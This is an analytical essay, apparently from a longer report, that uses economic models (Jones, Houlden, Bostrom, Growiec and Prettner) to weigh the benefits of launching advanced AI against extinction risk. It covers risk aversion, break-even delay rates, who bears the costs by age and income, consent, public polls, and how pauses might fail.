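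Both figures also depend on comparing AI with a world that never gets it or its medicine. If a delay means that lifespans double in 2045 instead of 2035, later generations live just as long either way, but they would lose everything in a catastrophe. Jones's 91% therefore gives someone who cares about the long-term future a reason to want AI eventually, but very little reason to want it ten years sooner.

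## Choosing a degree of risk aversion

Most of the calculations so far treat a 10% chance of losing everything as exactly a tenth as bad as losing it for certain. Few people think about large gambles that way. The best-known work on how much difference this makes for AI is Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (final version 2024). Its results depend heavily on γ, the measure of risk aversion from the section on lost growth.

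A coin flip can illustrate γ. Suppose heads doubles your income for life and tails cuts it. With γ = 1 (log utility), you would accept the flip as long as tails cut your income by no more than half. With γ = 2 the limit is a third, and with γ = 3 it is about a quarter.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones first imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they then consume the same amount forever.

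If growth is *g*, the yearly risk is δ and the AI runs for *T* years, consumption per person reaches *c* = e^(*gT*), with today's level set at 1. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), so expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*). Running the AI slightly longer adds welfare at a rate of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) and loses it at a rate of δ × *u*(*c*). The two are equal when

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

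Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

With γ = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

- Utility is *u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1/*c*, so *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*² and *c* × *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*.
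- Dividing the first by the last gives *v*(*c*) = *ūc* − 1.
- Today *c* = 1 and *v* = 6, so *ū* = 7.
- Setting 7*c* − 1 equal to 10 gives *c* = 11/7, so people should stop once they are 57% richer.
- At 10% growth that takes ln(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years.
- The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

Under log utility, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which rises far more slowly. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 3, society stops after 2.4 years at a risk of about 2%.

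At 10% growth and a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. In this model γ doesn't affect whether to start, because the first small step depends only on what a year of life is worth today. At that growth rate, starting makes sense if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, and γ then determines how far to go.

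Under log utility, running the AI for 40 years raises expected welfare by 12%, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. Stopping after 20 years would raise it by 9%, with an 18% chance of extinction. Even someone who fully accepts log utility therefore gives up little by being much more careful.

Jones calls his yearly risks made up. Another weakness of his model is that the economy never grows without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the growth and the risk over time. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and γ just above 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, the AI is no longer worth switching on at any discount rate below 7%.

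### The largest one-off risk worth taking

Jones's second model is closer to the launch described in earlier sections. In it, society either adopts AI permanently, running a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model counts future generations but gives later years less weight through a discount rate of 1% net of births.

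The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with successful AI. The death rate plus the net discount rate is 2%, so for γ = 2, total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*). This equals 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

The table gives the cutoffs for other cases. The row for γ = 1.5 applies the same formula, and the other rows are Jones's.

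| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth is barely more attractive than 10% growth, because utility can rise only from 6 today to its ceiling of 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, by raising the discounted average of future utility to 6.5. Infinite wealth therefore raises welfare only from 6.5 to 7, which justifies an extinction risk of at most 7.1%. With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and in the model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing, as will most readers.

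The ceiling may not be fixed, though. Houlden relays economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited money buys a better life today than it did a thousand years ago because there are better things to buy. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff for infinite wealth would rise from 7.1% to 54%. Evidence on how people value more of today's goods can't rule out a higher ceiling.

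The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, because these add more years instead of making each year richer. If AI halves the death rate, the combined discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the future contains a third more discounted years of life. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, however fast the value of extra money declines. With γ = 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth gives a cutoff of 26%, compared with 4.9% for 10% growth alone.

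The same model also gives break-even rates for delaying a launch, rather than choosing between now and never. The rates shown here are for a launch that is already nearly safe.

| γ | Break-even rate with 10% growth | Break-even rate if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.71 points | 1.1 points |
| 1.5 | 0.31 points | 0.74 points |
| 2 | 0.20 points | 0.65 points |
| 3 | 0.11 points | 0.59 points |

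If more danger remains at launch, the rates are lower. At a 10% risk, for instance, the 0.65 points become 0.46.

If AI only makes people richer, raising γ from 1.01 to 3 cuts the break-even rate for a year's delay by a factor of more than six. If AI also saves lives, the same change roughly halves the rate, and most of that drop happens before γ reaches 1.5. Someone who mainly hopes for growth from AI therefore needs to choose γ more precisely than someone who mainly hopes for medical advances.

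### Why another study tolerates almost no risk

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured values of γ at about 1.5, and Growiec and Prettner also treat 1.5 as realistic. With that value, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should build AI that takes over from humans only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come later, it would have to be at least 196 years away.

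In Jones's model, a risk of 10% is acceptable at the same γ, even with much slower growth. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies value a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. They appear to have measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year.

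Under log utility this does little harm, since a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. At γ = 1.5 it is worth about 430 years, or roughly $17 million for an average American, which is about 70 times Jones's figure. At γ = 2 it is worth 47,000 years. Tolerable risk therefore falls sharply as γ rises mostly because the assumed value of life rises. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the 0.28% becomes 16% and the 196 years become 63.

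Their log utility results are more useful for thinking about delay. With the same discount rate and growth, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, that loss keeps consumption about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. In their model, removing a 10% risk is therefore worth a delay of about seven years, so the break-even rate is about 1.4 percentage points of risk per year of delay.

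Growiec and Prettner also point out that the model uses γ to describe how willing humanity is to risk its own existence, while economists usually estimate it from choices such as how much people save or how they respond to financial risk. They call this uncharted territory, because nobody knows whether the same number applies to both. A reader who finds a 10% risk of extinction plainly unacceptable has reason to doubt the model as well as to choose a higher γ.

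### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety work has lowered the risk, but he leaves this option out of his models. Houlden adds it to the first model. In Houlden's version, the yearly risk of running the AI starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pause, while the economy keeps growing at its ordinary 2%.

The original results supported a pause only when γ, the degree of risk aversion, was close to 1. The pause was five years in one case, which lowered the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowered it to 0.27%. With γ at 2 or 3, the best plan seemed to be not to pause. This is odd, because more risk-averse people ought to be keener to reduce the risk.

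In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the program. It had stopped at local optima, which are plans that beat similar plans but not necessarily very different ones. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table.

Suppose γ = 2, AI brings 30% growth and the discount rate is 2%. Without a pause, it is best to run the AI for 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 2.4%. The best plan overall is to pause for about 15 years and then run the AI for about six, which lowers the total risk to 1.4%. With a discount rate of 4%, the best pause is five or six years.

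The pauses are long partly because AI doesn't save any lives in this model. A delay sacrifices only growth, which adds little to welfare at γ = 2, while extinction ends all future welfare. Including the deaths from delay in the model would shorten the pauses, as Jones's results for a halved death rate suggest. Even without those deaths, the 15-year pause raises total welfare by only about 1% over no pause.

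### Risk aversion over years of life

In Bostrom's model, γ instead describes how fast additional life loses value as a person has more of it, and his main value is 0.26. This isn't comparable to Jones's 2, because a person could care little about a second million dollars and still want a second century of life almost as much as the first.

Bostrom's utility function is *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *x* is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years a person can expect from now on. He bases γ on health-economics studies in which the utility of a lifespan rises roughly with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. He takes 0.74 as typical, so γ = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. Those studies concern ordinary lifespans, so applying their curve to 1,400 years extrapolates far beyond their data.

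A γ of 0.26 also implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Someone with that γ and 40 years left to live would accept a coin flip between 80 more years and nine, which many people would surely refuse.

With this setting, Bostrom's best waits get slightly longer. One version of his model assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. If it starts at 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years.

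The next table extends this to higher values. The middle column shows the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, assuming no discounting and the same quality of life after launch. The last column uses the settings just described and a 50% starting risk.

| γ over years of life | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 6.7 years |
| 0.26 | 93% | 8.4 years |
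| 0.5 | 83% | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12 years |
| 2 | None | 18 years |

Even strong risk aversion makes the wait less than three times as long. But the cutoff in the middle column falls sharply, and once γ reaches 1, launching now is never acceptable, however small the risk. This is mainly because the formula counts only life from today onwards, so a person who dies at an immediate launch has zero years of life, which is infinitely bad when γ is 1 or higher.

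The same feature produces some odd answers in Bostrom's table. With a 20% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 4.2 days. Four days of research barely lowers the risk, but the curve is so steep near zero that having those few days for certain is worth a slight delay.

Counting the years people have already lived removes the problem. Suppose someone is 30, would die at 70 without AI, and would live to 1,430 with it. Launching now is then better than never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 78% with γ = 1, 42% with γ = 2, or 18% with γ = 3. Those limits are still high, but they are far below 97%. Anyone who uses a γ of 1 or more for length of life should therefore count the whole lifespan.

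### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

At the end of his paper, Jones admits that his models treat the death of 10% of the population as no better or worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, but many people feel the second is worse, and Jones says taking this into account could lower his cutoffs.

The simple break-even rule makes the same assumption, since it sets deaths that are close to certain against a single gamble that everyone shares.

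*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) analyzes who should distinguish between the risk of ordinary death and the risk of extinction. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A person survives the year with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so the two risks are interchangeable for someone purely selfish. Someone who cares about a whole family line also counts births. If the birth rate is *b*, the line's expected size is multiplied by (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) each year. Births can offset ordinary deaths, and in a stable population they do, but they cannot offset extinction.

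If 830 million people died tomorrow, the world's population would return to its present size in about 13 years at today's rates of birth and death, whereas after extinction it would never recover. But recovery would not help the people who died, so someone who holds a person-affecting view may deny that the births make up for any of the deaths. For that person, the case for treating extinction as worse has to rest on what living people want to outlast them, such as their children, their work or their country.

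A person who cares mainly about grief and fairness among the living could still reasonably prefer the shared gamble, which carries a 90% chance that nobody dies. If a tenth of humanity is certain to die, almost everyone alive will lose friends or relatives, and the victims will have borne the whole burden for the others.

The calculation can include an aversion to extinction by giving each additional survivor less value than the last. If welfare rises with the number of survivors to the power *a*, the certain loss of a small share of the population counts only *a* times as much as an equal chance of extinction. The break-even rate then becomes *a* × 0.77 points, or about 0.38 points with a square root (*a* = 0.5).

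Bostrom's model already does something like this, though he doesn't present it that way. He averages out ordinary deaths before applying his curve, so risk aversion affects the launch gamble but hardly affects separate deaths. With γ = 0.26, a certain loss of a tenth of all life-years lowers welfare by 7.5%, while a 10% chance of losing all of them lowers it by 10%. Applying this difference to the simple rule would reduce the break-even rate from 0.77 to about 0.57 points.

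The choice matters even more when AI increases the population. Houlden shows that in Jones's first model, population growth of 1% a year while the AI runs exactly cancels a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society would then never have a reason to switch the AI off, even though humanity would probably be extinct within a century.

harsimony tries to prevent this kind of result by adding risk aversion over population size to Jones's second model. If AI brings infinite wealth and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who values every additional person equally accepts a 52% risk of extinction. When welfare rises only with the logarithm of population, the figure is 36%, and with a more sharply bending curve it is 8%.

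The 36% figure isn't reliable because harsimony sets the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive at the start are given no value. The 8% figure uses today's population, and at that size the logarithmic curve is so flat that additional people add almost nothing. That leaves the value of infinite wealth, so the figure is close to Jones's 7.1%.

Giving extinction extra weight can double-count future generations. If extinction is considered worse mainly because it prevents all later lives, the previous section's formula already counts those lives. A separate weight makes most sense in a calculation limited to people alive today, where it represents what they would lose if nobody came after them.

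## Checking who pays for delay and who bears the risk

The break-even rates so far are for an average person. But the people who die during a delay are mostly old or sick, while a failed launch kills people of every age. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

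### A man of 25 and a man of 80

In the 2025 exchange, Barnett cited American actuarial figures from 2019, according to which a typical man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, an average of 0.22% a year. An American man of 80 has about a 6% chance of dying within a year. If each man cares only about his own survival and AI would cure ageing, a year's delay has to cut catastrophe risk by about 0.22 percentage points for the younger man to break even, and by about 6 points for the older one.

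The table also covers the case where AI adds only 20 years of life, assuming the two men have about 53 and 8.4 years left. Its last two rows use the earlier timing example, in which the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year.

| | Man of 25 | World average | Man of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even rate if AI cures ageing | 0.22 points | 0.77 points | 6 points |
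| Break-even rate if AI adds 20 years | 0.06 points | 0.26 points | 4.2 points |
| Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, if AI adds 20 years | 27% | 33% | 70% |
| Best wait, if AI cures ageing | 15 years | 8.5 years | None |
| Chance of living to see a successful launch after 8.5 years | 95% | 91% | 45% |

An 8.5-year wait is best at the average death rate, but it isn't the best wait for either man. An immediate launch would give each man an 80% chance of benefiting. Waiting 8.5 years raises the younger man's chance to 95%, but lowers the older man's to about 45% because he will probably die before the launch.

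The average is also a poor guide to what most people would want for themselves. American men don't reach a 0.77% yearly risk of death until their mid-fifties, and most people in the world are younger than that. A majority voting purely in self-interest would therefore accept a delay in return for a smaller cut in the risk of catastrophe than the average implies.

The young and the old can both gain from waiting when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50% and a year's work removes a fifth of it, the risk falls by ten points. For the man of 80, a fall of only about 3.6 points would justify the wait, because even the later launch would have a 40% chance of killing him. Both men should therefore wait at least a year. At Barnett's 4% risk, their interests conflict. The older man should not wait at all, because his chance of dying within the year is higher than the whole risk from AI. The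 younger man should wait a year if the delay removes more than about 6% of the risk.

Nanda, who was in his mid-twenties, said that he would personally benefit greatly from slowing AI, given his beliefs about the danger, but that he would be much more opposed if he expected to die of old age within five years. He thought the 4.3% figure was too high for him because it includes men who are already ill. An AI research tool estimated his chance of dying over 20 years at 1.5 to 3%, with chronic illness accounting for 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If AI prevented only those deaths, his break-even rate would be 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points.

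Barnett asked whether Nanda had any old relatives he cared about. Caring about them would bring his interests closer to theirs. If the two men in the table were grandfather and grandson, and each valued the other's life as much as his own, both would have a break-even rate of about 3.1 points. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to have little effect on the overall result, because some grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would want to hurry for their parents' sake.

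### Rich and poor

In Jones's model, a year of life is worth more years of consumption to people with higher incomes. Under log utility, it is worth 2.4 years of consumption to someone living on $3 a day, 6 to an average American and 8.3 to someone who consumes $400,000 a year.

The table repeats the earlier calculation of lost growth for people at different incomes. In this calculation, AI raises everyone's growth from 2% to 10%, each person has 40 years left, and there are no medical benefits.

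| Yearly consumption | Break-even rate, log utility | Break-even rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 ($3 a day) | 1.8 points | Formula fails |
| $10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| $40,000 | 1.0 point | 0.29 points |
| $400,000 | 0.8 points | 0.03 points |

At γ = 2, the formula fails in the first row because it treats the life of someone that poor as not worth living, which is the calibration error described earlier. At higher consumption levels, the fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay is more than 40 times as large for someone who consumes $10,000 as for someone who consumes $400,000.

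These figures assume that poor people share fully in the growth. If they don't, they gain less from an early launch but still bear the full risk.

Counting people's interests in life-years avoids the far greater influence that a dollar total would give the rich. A year of life is worth about $3.3 million to the person who consumes $400,000 and about $2,600 to the person on $3 a day, so a dollar total would give the rich person's safety more than a thousand times the weight of the poor person's.

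### Giving priority to the worse off

Some policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, an approach called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain from taking the risk, and those who are old or sick can't wait for it to fall.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the 63 million people who die each year are among the 584 million aged 70 or over. Giving that group's interests double weight raises the simple break-even rate from 0.77 to 1.08 percentage points, and giving them half weight lowers it to 0.60. Many disagreements about the pace of safety research would change the rate by more than this.

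Poverty is a less reliable reason to hurry than Bostrom suggests. He says that people in poor countries, although younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, but a comparison of Africa and Europe suggests the opposite. Europeans live about 15 years longer, but their median age is about 43, compared with 19 in Africa. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, as Bostrom does for the world, leaves Africans with more remaining years. Africa's yearly death rate is also lower. If only deaths mattered, giving Africans extra weight would favour waiting, although their poverty means they have more to gain from growth.

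It is also unclear whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | Mostly the old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly people around 80, by his estimate | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
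| Having reached about 70 (the "full cup") | People under 70 | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. He gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose, and comparing whole lives explains why, since both would otherwise die at 30.

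Bostrom's estimate of who will have the shorter life depends on a forecast of life expectancy. At today's death rates, a man of 25 can expect to reach about 78 and a man of 80 about 88, so the younger man has the shorter life. Bostrom gets the opposite result by assuming that life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, which benefits the young most. The United Nations projects a slower global rise of about four years over three decades. At that pace the younger man would gain about seven years, which is not enough to catch up, so giving him extra weight would favour waiting. A breakthrough in life extension without AI would strengthen Bostrom's case, because anyone who died before it arrived would have a much shorter life than those who survived.

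Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without AI. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out. A ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had 70 fewer years of life than an 80-year-old who dies during a delay. A failed launch would give more than a billion children very short lives, and someone who gives most weight to the worst-off people would try especially hard to prevent that. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore support delay as easily as a faster launch.

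### Whether life after 70 adds much

On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that age adds little. Most of the extra centuries that AI might provide would be nearly worthless, although a better quality of life would still count. People over 70 therefore lose little by dying during a delay, while young people would lose years they have not yet had if a launch failed.

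Applying the view strictly cuts the simple break-even rate to about a third of its value. Leaving out everyone over 70 lowers it from 0.77 to 0.41 points. The rate falls further, to about 0.25 points, if people who die before 70 lose an average of 24 years before that age and a typical living person under 70 has 40 such years left.

Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people largely because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If AI restored an old person's health, and friends and family lived on too, he sees no reason why further years should stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. People making decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance.

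This is a convincing case against the claim that years after 70 are worth little to the person who lives them. It is weaker against a claim about fairness, because the patients were choosing between longer and healthier lives for themselves, not weighing their extra years against a child's first 70. Someone could agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another century and still think it wrong to gamble a child's ordinary lifespan to provide it. Bostrom separates the full cup from this "fair innings" view, which gives priority to people who have not had a normal lifespan, and notes that its standard would rise if people normally lived to 500. People don't normally live that long yet, so the fairness objection still applies to the decision to launch.

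### Who may take the risk

Someone could accept every number in a break-even calculation and still deny that an AI company has the right to act on it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He points out that the driver at least asks, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight billion people his products may endanger.

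The example makes the jump too easy to refuse, because the passengers would lose only time, while a delay to AI would also lead to deaths. If one passenger were bleeding to death, the jump might be worth the risk. The driver would still have to ask the others, so a favourable calculation does not remove the need for consent.

Häggström concedes that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't work for whole societies, because if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. He asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *full speed ahead*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

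A majority vote would not resolve the conflict between young and old, because younger voters could choose a delay that most 80-year-olds would not survive, without their consent. A supporter of Häggström could reply that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Many people believe that, but they would still have to decide how many deaths from delay to accept.

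To the reader who compared his 97% cutoff to killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for centuries, Bostrom replied that his later models include some of what the cutoff leaves out, and that none of them supports a policy by itself. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. With a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the basic timing model recommends launching when the risk is still 32%. If only living people's life expectancy counts, that is as good as killing 32% of humanity for certain to give everyone else very long lives. (With the actual death rate, the figure is about 12%.)

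Bostrom's distinction between letting technology advance and killing people by lottery is a better defence for a government that fails to stop a launch than for a company that carries one out, because a company that knowingly takes a 32% risk of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

People can also set a fixed limit on the risk they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% from continued AI development, which Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". In the timing example, a 2% limit would mean waiting about ten years. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well above 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up.

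### What polls show about public risk tolerance

American polls from 2026 show widespread worry about AI but don't measure how much extinction risk people would accept in return for cures or higher incomes. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity. Public First ran the poll online from 13 to 15 September, and 78% of respondents saw at least some risk of this happening, including 17% who thought it almost certain. These figures come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that gives no sample size.

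Two of its questions were about trade-offs. In one, 48% supported pausing more advanced systems, saying existing ones are advanced enough, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. In the other, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if safety required it, and 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. By Sputnik's account, neither question mentioned deaths from delay or how much the risk would fall, so the answers don't imply a break-even rate.

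Other polls suggest that Americans want caution rather than a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that, regardless of its potential benefits, creating AI would be wrong.

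Kruger's web page *should we build asi* comes closer to the right question by letting visitors vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want, and everyone has more wealth than today's richest person. But the page's visitors are not a representative sample, and they cannot vote to wait for a safer launch.

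Writers on both sides have guessed what people would choose. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström expects the average person to find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Barnett suspects that most people would prefer a century of utopia followed by painless extinction to two hellish years followed by a painful death and replacement by other humans. One of Bostrom's critics is confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. All three could be right, since people can care about humanity's survival without putting it above everything else.

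A survey could measure the break-even rate directly by asking people to choose between two launch dates, given the risk at each and the number of people expected to die in between. It would vary these numbers until respondents found the two dates equally good. The results would need to be reported by age because, among men who care only about their own survival, an 80-year-old needs about 27 times as large a fall in risk as a 25-year-old to justify waiting.

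## Allowing for failed pauses and for other ways to cut risk

The calculations so far compare an early launch with a delay that ends on time and gives safety researchers the whole period to work. In practice, some developers may evade a pause, or it may break down early or never end. Governments can also spend money on safety, hold back only the most dangerous systems, or pay for research on ageing.

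### Pauses that make AI less safe than planned

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing AI's benefits. Most of them would reduce the gain in safety. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret programmes. An exemption for national security would push work towards the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Badly designed rules may keep researchers busy with compliance while the dangers remain.

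A pause may also come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Supporters of an early pause argue that nobody can stop AI at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, and that a first pause would make a second one easier. Nobody has tested either view, so choosing between them is a matter of political judgement.

Another problem is *overhang*. During a ban on training larger systems, chips and algorithms keep improving. When the ban ends, companies can use all of that progress at once, so AI advances in one jump instead of several steps, and researchers miss the chance to find faults in the systems in between.

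Better algorithms can also undermine a pause while it lasts. Carlsmith points out that governments can track computing power far more easily than research on algorithms, so any computers outside government control become more useful every year. If algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a dangerous system each year, then after five years a secret data centre would need only about 3% of the computing power required today.

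Some entries on Bostrom's list concern the campaign for a pause more than the pause itself. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, later warnings will be taken less seriously. AI companies may also unite against the campaign and sideline their safety researchers. These are reasons for caution about campaigning, but they don't show that a pause would be a mistake if governments were ready to carry one out. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might still do some good, for example by making safety funding look like a moderate alternative.

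To include failures in the break-even rule, let *b* be the fall in risk that would justify the delay if it were certain to work. Suppose the pause has a chance *f* of achieving nothing and raising the risk by *h* points, and a chance *k* of never ending, which is as bad as *c* points of extinction risk. A successful pause then has to lower the risk by

[(1 − *k*)*b* + *fh* + *kc*]/(1 − *f* − *k*)

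The table starts from the simple rule's 0.77 points a year and adds one problem at a time. The last row sets *c* to 97, which applies if AI would cure ageing and the launch would be nearly safe.

| What might go wrong | Fall in risk needed, one-year pause | Fall in risk needed per year, five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 points | 0.77 points |
| 30% chance that the pause achieves nothing | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
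| 30% chance that it raises the risk by one point | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| The same, and a 2% chance that it never ends | 4.4 points | 1.8 points |

Some dangers come with any pause, however short, so a long pause carries less of this danger per year. This favours one long pause over several short ones, unless a longer pause is also more likely to become permanent.

The formula overstates the loss from a pause that fails because the work moves abroad. If the work continues there at full speed, AI's benefits arrive more or less on schedule, and few people die because of the pause. The only loss is the additional danger from a less careful developer.

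### Pauses that never end

Other failures can make a pause more harmful. Bostrom suggests it could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. It would leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and enforcing it might require a system of control that outlasts the need for it. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban, which would be the worst of these outcomes for people alive today.

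Suppose successful AI would give people 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 without it. A permanent ban would then take 1,360 years from each person, so a 2% chance of a ban takes 27.2 years in expectation. Two percentage points of extinction risk at launch take 28 years in expectation, so the two risks are almost equally bad for people alive today.

The loss is smaller if the eventual launch would be dangerous or if AI would add less to people's lives. The next table converts a 2% chance of a permanent ban into percentage points of extinction risk.

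| Catastrophe risk at the eventual launch | If AI gives people 1,400 years | If AI gives people 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | A gain of 0.3 points |

In the bottom right case, a permanent ban is better for present people than the launch it prevents. Someone who thinks superintelligence will stay very dangerous and will extend lifespans only a little therefore has no reason to fear that a pause might become permanent.

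Bostrom describes two ways in which a temporary pause could keep being renewed. First, people weigh immediate costs much more heavily than distant ones, so when the launch date arrives they may postpone it, and do the same on each later date. Second, the people in charge may always belong to a group that benefits from waiting, because they are neither very old nor very ill. By the time their wait is over, a new group with its own reasons for delay has replaced them.

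The second mechanism is less of a worry if safety research keeps advancing. In the timing model, the risk at which people should launch doesn't depend on the date. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch for 25-year-old men is when the risk has fallen to about 0.7%, and the same threshold applies to the next generation of 25-year-olds. The wait becomes endless only if research stalls or each generation sets a stricter standard than the last.

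The chance of a permanent ban also depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company pauses to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, but says current leads are a few months. In his model that could still be valuable, because the risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives. A government moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to outlast its usefulness if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. An international ban with strict enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

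Strict enforcement therefore makes a harmful leak less likely but a permanent pause more likely. Suppose it cuts the chance of a harmful leak in a one-year pause from 30% to 10%, but adds a 1% chance that the pause never ends. The reduction in catastrophic risk needed to break even then rises from 1.5 percentage points to 2.1, so the stricter pause is worse for present people hoping for very long lives. A limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

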